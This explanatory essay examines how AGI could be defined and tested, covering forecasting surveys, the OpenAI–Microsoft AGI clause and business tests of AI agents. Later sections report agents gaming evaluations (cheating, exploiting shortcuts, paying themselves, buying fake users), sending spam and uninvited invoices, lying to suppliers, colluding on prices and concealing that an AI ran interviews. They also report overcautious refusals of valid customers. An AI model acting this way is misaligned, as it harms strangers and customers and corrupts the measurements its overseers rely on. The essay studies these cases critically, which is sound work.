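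Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This difference seems unlikely to explain the gap, because it would require many researchers to have read the wording very closely and to expect a catastrophe that holds AI back for decades.

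The two words may also have made respondents think of different kinds of work. "Task" can suggest something short and well defined that a person does at a computer, while "occupation" is more likely to bring to mind physical jobs, such as nursing or electrical work. Respondents who expected robots to lag far behind chatbots would then give a much later date for occupations.

Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would replace everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake by describing the 2116 forecast as requiring economic deployment, which the survey had told respondents to disregard.

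The questions asked before the one about full automation may also have affected the answers, by making full automation seem remote. Respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Researchers in the survey also estimated dates for individual tasks such as folding laundry, and they expected most of those to be feasible within ten years.

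Statistical methods also affect the dates. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so 2116 is far beyond any date they considered. Researchers fit a curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgment. But the curves are probably not the main cause of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, which were 4 and 14 years away and well within the range respondents considered. Full automation of occupations was 3.5 times as far away as that of tasks at the 10% level and 3.9 times as far at the 50% level, so the two groups disagreed by about the same proportion at both levels.

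The most plausible explanation therefore seems to be that people pictured different things and were influenced by the examples they had just considered. Researchers could test this by asking the same people both questions and having anyone who gives different dates explain why. Pooling the two sets of answers gives 2073, but that date isn't a forecast for either event.

Smaller changes in wording matter too. In the 2023 survey, people asked for probabilities at fixed years gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 34 years, while those asked for years at fixed probabilities gave the same chance within 17 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they do not know which is more accurate.

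### Newer surveys and expert panels

AI Impacts, the group behind these surveys, has since published a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought".

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records of predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

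This definition addresses several problems with the employment test by leaving out physical work, limiting the cost and comparing AI with how well people performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise as workers adopt AI. It is also stricter than the definition in a 2019 survey covered in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). That survey's definition required machines to outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks.

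The panelists, however, forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, not when it would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it did happen, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047, and experts gave a 75% chance of it happening by 2065. After allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance by the late 2050s, several years later than the headline figure of 2050.

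Such forecasts are easy to misreport. In an earlier round, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23% if every panelist were sure that exactly 23% would choose "rapid", and the chance of a majority choosing it would then be zero. The institute later corrected its wording.

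The experts' dates may also be too late, because AI has beaten their short-term forecasts. They expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026. Soon after that survey closed, newer results led the Forecasting Research Institute to conclude, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Participants in a forecasting exercise by the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop, expected much faster progress. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They had chosen to take part, so they probably included many enthusiasts, but they had been about right on benchmark scores in 2025.

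### The AGI clause

For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, which it gained when it invested in 2019, were set to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies tried to make this condition workable. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. The companies also had opposite interests, since an early declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from its obligations and ended Microsoft's rights.

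In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

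Accountants can check a profit, and neither company would have to define intelligence. But a $100 billion profit is a poor sign of generality. Apple has earned about that much in a single year, largely by selling phones. A company with a popular but limited chatbot could earn $10 billion a year and reach the total in a decade without improving its product. A company could also build general AI and make little money from it. If several companies had equally good systems, competition could push prices down to the cost of running them, and most of the benefit would go to customers.

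The reported wording was less precise than it looked because it referred to the *ability* to generate profits. OpenAI might have argued that a new system would eventually earn $100 billion, and Microsoft might have disputed the sales forecast. Someone would have had to judge what the system could do, as with the later version of Nilsson's employment test.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Until the panel did so, OpenAI would continue its payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless.

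A panel can consider evidence that people writing a formula would not anticipate. It could notice that most of the profits came from advertising, or that a model had passed every exam but could not learn a new job. However, its verdict is hard to predict, especially without a published definition. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause to the judge who could not define obscenity but knew it when he saw it.

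The choice of panelists could easily decide the outcome. Suppose 40% of qualified experts think a certain system is AGI. A panel of five chosen at random would have a majority in favor about 32% of the time. If 60% thought so, the figure would be 68%. A larger panel would reflect expert opinion more reliably, but the experts may have interests at stake. Another user of Manifold's weak AGI market refused to bet because "industry experts" would settle it, and the user considered them biased.

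No panel ever had to rule, because in April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The payments stay at 20% of revenue up to an undisclosed cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft keeps its license until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. By the time Greg Brockman spoke of the beginning of the AGI era five months later, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

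Nobody can dispute a calendar date, even though it has nothing to do with general AI. Both companies were planning enormous investments and evidently valued that certainty more than a clause that tracked the technology.

### Precision and meaning

A criterion precise enough to settle a dispute tends to become a worse measure of the idea it stands for. The people who write it choose tasks that seem at the time to require general ability, then have to keep the wording fixed so that nobody can change the rules midway. Developers find ways to do some of the tasks without general ability, and other tasks turn out to depend on something irrelevant, such as a mistaken answer key. Changing the criterion can make it a better measure again, but is unfair to people who have already made forecasts. Leaving the decision to a panel avoids the problem only because the panel can change how it interprets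 the wording.

Using several criteria together helps. In January 2015, about 50 leading researchers met in Austin, Texas, to update the Turing test and settled on a competition with multiple events. According to Scientific American, the organizers reasoned that no single test measures intelligence, just as no single test measures athletic ability. One event was the Winograd Schema Challenge. Language models can now pass it, so it would have been a poor choice as the only test.

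The benefit depends on how many criteria a system has to meet. Suppose there are four, and that a general system meets each with probability 0.9 and any other system with probability 0.3. If the results are independent, an observer who starts with a 10% belief that a system is general should update as follows:

| Rule | Chance that a general system passes | Chance that another system passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
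|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single criterion | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| All four | 66% | 0.8% | 90% | 3.7% |
| At least three of four | 95% | 8% | 56% | 0.6% |

Requiring a system to pass all four tests makes a pass very convincing, but a third of general systems would fail. Both Metaculus questions use this rule, so a single Atari game or model car can delay the result. Accepting three out of four makes a failure much more informative but produces more false passes.

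In practice, criteria are not independent. Better language models improved scores on the SAT and the Winograd questions at about the same time, so passing both was not much more informative than passing one. Combining tests with different weaknesses is better. A system that completed most of the Remote Labor Index, held a randomly chosen job for three months and made a profit from its own business idea would be hard to dismiss as narrow. A shortcut that worked on one of these tests would probably not work on the others.

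Forecasters can also publish a separate date for each criterion, which would show whether a later median reflected slower progress in AI or only a lack of attention to the video game criterion. A contract has to specify consequences, but it can tie them to different events. Microsoft and OpenAI could have made payments depend on revenue and access to research depend on a panel's verdict, without agreeing on a single moment when AGI arrived.

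## How a pass or a failure can mislead

Combining tests helps most when their errors have different causes. An AI could reach $1 million because it was lucky, or because people had quietly done the hardest part. Another could lose its whole stake because a bank froze its account. Testers can reduce most of these errors, but the remedies take time and money, and some interfere with others.

### A lucky million

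Suppose an AI taking Suleyman's modern Turing test ignores business and gambles its $100,000. Wins and losses in a fair bet cancel out on average, so a series of fair bets leaves the gambler with an average of $100,000, however cleverly it chooses them. If it cannot borrow, it can never end up with less than nothing. Let *p* be the chance that it finishes with at least $1 million. Those lucky runs alone contribute at least *p* × $1 million to the average, and the other runs cannot pull the average back down, because none of them ends below zero. Therefore:

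*p* × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000, so *p* ≤ 1/10

A gambler can get close to this limit even in a casino, where the bets are slightly worse than fair. Someone who puts $27,300 on each of three numbers in European roulette has a 3 in 37 chance, or about 8%, of ending up with just over $1 million.

That may be tolerable for a single attempt announced in advance, but a famous test would attract many entrants. If 20 of them gamble independently, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The public would hear much more about a winner than about the entrants who failed.

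A pass is weaker evidence that a system is capable when it comes from many attempts. Suppose a capable system would pass half the time and an incapable one 10% of the time, and an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain system is capable. If the system passes on its only attempt, the observer should raise that estimate to 36%. If 20 copies of the system try independently and the observer knows only that at least one passed, the estimate should rise to just 11%.

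Borrowing makes an AI more likely to pass by luck. An AI that borrows another $100,000 starts with $200,000 and needs $1.1 million to repay the loan and keep $1 million, so its chance of passing by luck can be as high as 18%. The lender bears much of the risk. Online shops often borrow without a formal loan, when suppliers let them pay later or customers pay before delivery.

Suleyman's original wording makes it harder to pass by luck, because the AI must make its money on a retail web platform. It could not play roulette, but it could spend everything on one fashionable toy, or on trading cards that might jump in price. For a seller with no special knowledge, most such bets lose money on average after fees, shipping and unsold stock. The chance of a lucky pass is therefore probably well below 10%, though not zero.

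In January 2026 Suleyman asked instead whether an agent could "legally turn" $100,000 into $1 million (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). This version rules out fraud but, as quoted, no longer mentions retail, so an agent could pass by winning at a casino. Hackaday suggested that a spreadsheet script for studying mutual funds might be enough to pass. Mutual funds hardly ever grow tenfold in a few months, but a script that bought very risky stock options might be nearly as likely to pass as a gambler.

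Luck affects simulations too. In *KiranaBench* (2026), each model ran a simulated neighborhood shop for three different 30-day periods. One model, Gemma 4, made 37,226 rupees in its best period and lost 40,762 in its worst. Scores vary between runs even on programming tests, which have no customers or weather. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested six agent setups ten times each on the same benchmark and concluded that many published improvements are small enough to be noise.

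### Systems built for one market

A system can also make money reliably in one market and be useless everywhere else. Trading firms have used such programs for decades.

A specialized program can outperform general models at running a simulated business. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models $80,000 each to run a wholesale shop that sells across borders. The best model finished with an average of $188,488, while a program designed by experts finished with $436,195, using only information that was also available to the models. The program estimated demand, updated its estimates from sales, and used them to set prices, advertising and restocking. In KiranaBench, a scripted shopkeeper earned 103,434 rupees, nearly three times what Gemma 4 earned in its best month.

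The skill in these programs came from the people who wrote them, much as KAIST's engineers prepared their robot for flat floors by giving it knee wheels. A company could try to pass Suleyman's test in a similar way. It could hire experienced sellers to find a promising product, then write their suppliers and pricing rules into a language model's scaffold, so that the model would carry out a plan people had already made.

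Brandon Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, wanted benchmarks to require breadth, as Cohen did. The organizer of a business test could get some breadth by choosing the market at random and announcing it only on the first day.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Rohrer imagines a company that judges workplace safety by the number of reported injuries. The simplest way to get a perfect score is for nobody to work. The ranking in Make Me a Million-Bench had the same flaw, since an agent could have won by leaving its money in the bank.

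A score depends partly on ability and partly on peculiarities of the test. When nobody is trying to raise the score, the peculiarities affect all systems in much the same way, so differences in scores mostly reflect ability. Once sales or prestige depend on the result, developers have a reason to raise the score in the easiest way available, which is often to tune a system to the test rather than make it more capable.

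The simplest example is a task that has leaked into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, was for a time a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop using the benchmark, which OpenAI had helped create, partly because the tasks had increasingly appeared in models' training data. OpenAI compared this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. Business tests can leak too. While playing a vending machine simulation, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about it.

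Agents also look for shortcuts during tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of hacking tests tried to get around the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs.

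The rate of cheating can be much higher when a shortcut is easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and judged that agents had exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Telling agents to produce valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted work they had recognized as invalid. *CheatBench* (2026) found frequent cheating across ten kinds of task. The rate depended on the task's wording, the agent's tools and how the grader behaved, so no single figure from these studies applies to business tests.

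Some benchmarks are so easy to exploit that a high score isn't evidence of ability unless someone checks how the agent got it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated system that examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found ways to get nearly perfect scores on most of them without solving a single task.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this sort of exploitation from a model behaving differently because it detects that it is being tested. Exploiting the scoring raises a model's score, whereas detecting a test can raise or lower it, and may have lowered Fable 5.2's score in the vending simulation.

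Money in a bank account is harder to fake than a file that a grading program reads, but an agent can still inflate its results. In the seven-agent trial by Bottleneck Labs, an agent based on Grok 4.5 paid itself $5, which the testers had to leave out of its revenue. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol ran a health app and bought fake users, according to *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026). The app's growth from 61 to 66 users that day is therefore poor evidence of demand. Just before the deadline, an agent could also take payments for goods it would never deliver, so that the refunds came after the final count.

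Fixing each trick as it appears may not be enough. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that reward hacking has a structural cause, because it has persisted across generations of models despite better training. The paper also quotes a former leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, who warned that better tools make a model more useful but also give it more ways to game its score. This warning applies to an agent running a business, which has many tools.

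### Help from the testers

In March 2023 the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a $100 budget and had it act as an entrepreneur under the name HustleGPT. According to ACS, GPT-4 proposed a cheap domain name and a website about eco-friendly products. But Fall carried out the instructions, so any profit would have been partly Fall's achievement.

Later agents could do more on their own, but they still started with a lot of help. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent started with a bank account, a payment card, an email address and a working app with existing users. The testers had also arranged App Store permissions in advance so that Apple's manual checks would not interrupt the run.

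The agent earned nothing anyway. Andon Labs similarly reported in 2025 that none of its vending agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its staff. These trials therefore produced no success that hidden help could call into question. Hidden help will matter more as agents approach break-even, where a little advice could turn a loss into a profit.

Suleyman's test lets a person approve the AI's decisions, which can greatly improve its results. Suppose only one in ten of an agent's business ideas would make money. If the approver can recognize those ideas and rejects the rest, the agent will need ten proposals on average to get one approved, but every business it opens will make money.

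Testers may also pay for things that a business owner would have to buy. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents spent about $360 on their businesses and $2,800 on computing in 72 hours. Leaving out computing would have excluded almost 90% of the cost.

The value of publicity is harder to estimate. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Fable 5.2 paid at most about $2.60 per ad click. At that rate, a news story that sent 20,000 readers to an AI-run shop would be worth up to $52,000 of advertising, or about half the starting money in Suleyman's test. Curious readers are probably less likely to buy than people searching for the product, but a shop run by a well-known AI company would still have a big advantage over one run by an unknown company.

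### Work that only looks good

Many tests rely on a grader to judge the work. Microsoft describes an agent that confirmed a special request on a customer's booking but never entered it in the system. A grader who read only the conversation would have passed the agent, and the customer would have discovered the mistake at check-in. Microsoft's benchmark of 507 business tasks therefore checks the changes to the records as well as the agent's report.

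An AI-run shop can also look more successful than it is. PYMNTS had described business at Andon Labs' Stockholm café as booming, but about four weeks after the café opened, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent was driving it out of business. By then the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

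It was too early to accept either description, and Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained much of the spending. But some of it clearly reflected bad judgment, such as buying 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that the café lost $6,000 under Gemini before a GPT model replaced it.

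### Capable systems that fail

Some obstacles have nothing to do with business ability. Websites often ask for a date of birth, which an AI does not have. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one, calling it "a false statement about identity", while Gemini 4 Neon made one up. If testers leave such obstacles in place and offer no help, they give dishonest agents an advantage. It seems fairer for testers to open the necessary accounts before the test, as long as they disclose this and do the same for every entrant.

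Excessive caution can look like incompetence. In Make Me a Million-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra turned away several customers under the 24-hour delivery rule, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Testers could clarify the rule and run the business again. If the agent then made sales, its first result would have reflected the wording of the rule more than its ability to sell.

Agents that do nothing are harder to excuse. In Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent trial, nearly all the agents chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. Their instructions were to make as much money as they could, starting immediately. A person who responded like that would show little business sense, so this looks like a real failure.

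Short trials also make failure more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol had 24 hours to expand the health app and lost about three of them to problems with the Chrome browser, according to 褚. Under its instructions, the company would close unless revenue and user numbers grew significantly, and unspent money would count for nothing. Those terms, which an owner with a longer future would have had little reason to accept, encourage quick spending instead of the slower work of finding out what customers want.

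The season also affects the result. Make Me a Million-Bench began on November 30, and several of its businesses depended on Christmas. One of them, Santa Picked Up, made four of Fable 5.2's 11 sales, according to Andon Labs. It would probably have sold nothing in February, when other ideas might have done better.

Sometimes a model fails because the test is wrong. OpenAI examined the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer might have scored only around 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could easily have been mistaken for slow progress in programming ability. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

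Weak scaffolds, such as those in the early runs of the Remote Labor Index, can have the same effect.

### How many people would pass?

Hackaday objected that by Suleyman's measure, "most of us aren't intelligent, either". Suleyman had said that the test was about capability rather than intelligence, but the objection is still a good reason not to read much into a failure. Nobody has tested a large group of people to see how many could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year, and staying open is much easier than growing tenfold.

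Without a human baseline, even a long series of failures can be hard to interpret. All 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money. The table shows how surprising that would be for 15 human founders working independently under the same conditions:

| Chance that one human founder makes a profit | Chance that all 15 lose money |
|---|---|
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 40% | 0.05% |

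If a typical founder had a 5% chance of making a profit in 77 hours, the AI results would be unremarkable, but if the chance were 40%, the same results would be strong evidence that the models were much worse than people. The 5% figure seems closer to the truth for a new website with no customers, but that is only a guess.

Existing human baselines can differ enormously. The human baseline for Andon Labs' current vending simulation is $63,000, but in the original version it was $844, according to IntuitionLabs. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of the current baseline and 18 times the original one. Changes to the simulation may explain part of the gap, but the higher figure is also an estimate of excellent play rather than of how well an ordinary person does.

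Testers also have to decide which people to compare the AI with. In a business test, a typical online seller could represent Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level, and one of the most successful sellers in the country could represent their "Exceptional" level.

### What the remedies cost

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck. Pan and colleagues ran each of 15 models ten times in Business Arena. The models lost money in 51% of the runs, and only four kept their starting capital in all ten. Five runs per model were usually enough to rank the models. Separate sets of five runs produced the same leading group in 98.7% of comparisons.

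However, all of those runs used the same market conditions. More repetitions cannot show that a model would do badly in a different market, and KiranaBench suggests that changing the month can turn a profit into a loss. Testers with a limited budget should therefore vary the market before adding many runs in the same one.

Simulations can make tests cheaper to repeat. According to ZenML, Andon Labs makes simulated copies of its real businesses. Pan and colleagues can save a simulated business partway through so that different models continue from the same point. But a simulation leaves out anything its designers did not think of, such as reporters in a newsroom persistently trying to get free snacks.

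Simple programs are a useful and fairly cheap baseline. *KiranaBench* ran four scripted shops before testing any models. The best-run shop made a good profit, and one that nobody managed lost 114,995 rupees, so readers can place a model's result between the two. Pan and colleagues also used programs to check what their simulation rewards. For example, prices that covered all costs earned $50,300 more than extremely high ones, which suggests that an agent couldn't succeed just by overcharging. A human baseline costs much more because people must be paid for months of work.

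Testers should also fix the rules in advance, which prevents them from explaining away a result they dislike but also from correcting an unfair rule during the test. They should look for loopholes before any agent does. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the automated system in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

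Full logs let outsiders look for hidden help and fake sales. Bottleneck Labs published the full logs of its seven agents, which used their tools 27,053 times. But published logs can become training data, and a later model might learn from them which products sold. Testers could avoid this by releasing the logs only after the test and never using the same markets again, but they would then need a steady supply of new markets.

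### A better test

Repeating Suleyman's test would make a lucky pass unlikely. Suppose a capable system succeeds half the time and a gambler one time in ten. If passing required at least five successes in 14 attempts, the capable system would pass 91% of the time and the gambler less than 1%. The 14 attempts would put $1.4 million at risk. If a capable system succeeded only one time in five, a test nearly as reliable would need about 150 attempts and $15 million.

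Lowering the target would save money but make luck more of a problem. By the same reasoning as before, a gambler's best chance is the starting money divided by the target. That is 50% for doubling the money and 98% for making a 2% profit. A test with a low target therefore has to restrict where the profit comes from. One possible design is:

- **Markets:** An organizer with no stake in any AI company draws 180 small markets at random, such as amateur astronomers in Canada. The organizer assigns 60 to the AI, 60 to experienced human founders and 60 to a simple program that resells popular goods at a fixed markup.
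- **Time and money:** Each business gets $5,000 and runs for six months. The AI and the founders learn their markets on the first day and decide what to sell. Two further months allow for refunds and complaints.
- **Success:** A business succeeds if it makes a profit from sales to at least 50 unrelated customers, none of whom provides more than a tenth of its revenue.
- **Help:** Clerks open accounts, sign documents and send parcels for all three groups. They give no advice and record everything they do. The organizer doesn't publicize the businesses.
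- **Records:** The organizer publishes the rules before the test and the logs afterward.

The rule about customers makes it much harder to pass by making one lucky bet or paying oneself. The program's results show how far a simple formula can get, and the founders' results show how hard the task is for people. All the businesses open on the same day, so a bad season would affect the three groups about equally.

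With sixty businesses per group, the test would have about an 80% chance of telling people from the program at the usual 95% confidence level, if people succeeded 30% of the time and the program 10%. It would have the same chance of telling the AI from the program if the AI were as good as people. Showing that the AI was no more than ten percentage points worse than people would take about 260 businesses in the AI group and 260 in the human group.

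The smaller version would cost a little over $3 million, not counting the clerks. The businesses would need $900,000 in starting money, some of which the organizer would get back. Paying each founder $15,000 would cost another $900,000. Six months of computing would cost about $24,000 per AI business, or $1.4 million in total, at the rate Bottleneck Labs' agents used it. A $5,000 business could rarely earn enough to cover either the founder's pay or the computing, so the main result should leave out both. A second result should deduct them to show whether the AI would be worth using.

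An AI company or a government institute could afford this, but the eight-month wait for results would be a bigger drawback. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose tenfold in the nine months to November 2026, so the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the results came out.

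## The dangers of running such tests

The test just outlined would expose real customers to 60 AI-run businesses for six months. In much smaller trials, agents have already sent spam and billed strangers for work that nobody ordered, and one interviewed job applicants without volunteering that it was an AI. A successful agent would also be harder to control, because it could cover its own costs.

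### Spam and false invoices

In the health app trial, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol $350 and told it to "grow this business as much as possible, now". The agent made some useful changes to the app's code, then spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to advertise. It could not post on sites such as Reddit, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple or Meta. As the deadline approached, it paid $99.50 for 50 testers to raise the user count, and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app. It also sent many emails to people testing early versions of the app.

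The agent asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome if it could advertise on the group's forum. The founder agreed and, after a bot check blocked the agent, posted the message for it. He didn't seem to mind, but he was doing unpaid work for someone else's experiment.

Bottleneck Labs published the results of its trial of seven models in September 2026. Each model had $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and a way to take card payments, and was instructed to "Make as much money as you can, starting now." In 72 hours the agents attracted only 11 genuine visitors, but they sent 2,797 emails and issued $12,431 in invoices to people who had ordered nothing.

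Nearly all of the invoices came from Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It set up a service for auditing software projects and emailed free reports to the projects' owners. When it reached its email provider's limit, it bought a subscription to another provider, which blocked it after 113 more messages. It then turned to the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices on a seller's behalf, and sent 50 of them, for between $49 and $599 each. Its recorded reasoning includes the question of whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, and the conclusion that this was "a legitimate sales action".

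Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from Hacker News and offered to rewrite their résumés. One of them complained publicly about getting about three emails a day. Grok also reached its email limit and switched to invoices, which totaled $81.

Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and canceled the invoices before anyone paid, but it noticed the problem only when people wrote in to complain about the spam. Qwen's invoices averaged $247, so a single payment would have made it the top earner of the seven.

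### Lies and price-fixing in simulated shops

Agents have also been dishonest in simulated businesses. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure or its reasoning shows it made the number up. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers in tests published in September 2026. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to withdraw, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

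Some models also try to fix prices when they compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran neighboring machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The models could report each other by email to "management", which always replied that it might or might not act and never did.

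Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Two equally collusive models would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so this is only moderate evidence of a real difference. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games.

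Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a deal that could pass as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model may therefore behave worse in a simulation than it would toward real people. But Qwen and Grok billed real people, so the misconduct probably isn't only a product of simulation.

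### How far the instructions were to blame

An agent that literally follows an instruction to make "as much money as you can" has no reason to care about other people except as a source of money. Andon Labs similarly tells the agent in its vending simulation that it will be judged "solely" on its final bank balance. A human employee given such an instruction would assume that the employer did not want fraud.

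However, models behave very differently under the same instructions. In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it earned more than any of the three models that did. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas its predecessor colluded in every game. The instructions seem to create pressure to cheat, and a model's training affects whether it does.

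Testers could measure the effect of the instructions by giving the same models two versions, one of which also tells them to obey the law and leave strangers alone. A general appeal to behave well might not achieve much, since such an appeal barely reduced cheating in the BAITBENCH study.

A specific ban, like the one on contacting strangers in Make Me a Million-Bench, may work better. Faisal's account describes promises of things a business did not yet have, but no spam. That trial also used different models, so the ban may not fully explain the difference.

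### People who never agreed to take part

Some people involved in a live trial have agreed to more than others. Staff at an AI-run café know that an AI manages them, and customers usually do too. The job seekers on Hacker News had not agreed to anything, and they first learned of the experiment from an advertisement in their inboxes.

Some job applicants at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, may not have known that an AI was interviewing them. PYMNTS reports that the shop's agent, Luna, chose not to tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. When one asked why its camera was off, it replied truthfully that it was an AI and had no face. Luna also made false statements about selling tea and signing the lease, though these may have been mistakes rather than lies.

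Luna watched its employees through security cameras. After seeing one use a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the rules in the staff handbook. It could also hear customers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna overheard that a reporter was in the shop and displayed an enthusiastic note on its touchscreen. Human managers also monitor staff, but they rarely listen to every conversation.

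Other burdens are small but fall on people with little say in the tests. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays an account of an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

University researchers who experiment on people normally need their consent or an ethics board's approval. US federal rules on human subjects mostly cover research that the government funds or regulates, so a private company testing a business agent may not need either.

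### Who is legally responsible

An AI agent cannot own property or be sued, so courts look for a responsible person or company, usually whoever deployed the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a company running a test should expect to be bound by most of the contracts its agent makes.

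Responsibility is harder to assign for offenses that depend on intent. Fraud generally requires intent to deceive, but nobody at Bottleneck Labs knew about the invoices when Qwen sent them. A court would have to ask whether the testers had been reckless. Their first trial had already ended in spam, which would make recklessness easier to argue.

Competition law raises a similar problem. In the United States, price-fixing is a crime that requires an agreement between competitors. If two shops' AI agents agree on a minimum price by email and neither owner knows, it is unclear whether the owners have agreed to anything. Companies are often liable for deals their employees make, and a court might treat deals made by agents the same way. If the agents arrived at the same high price without communicating, there might be no agreement to punish.

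The rules on spam are clearer. US law allows companies to send unsolicited advertising by email, but they must include a postal address and stop when the recipient asks. Several of the people Grok emailed asked it to stop. An agent that ignores such requests puts its owner in breach of the law, even if the owner never sees them.

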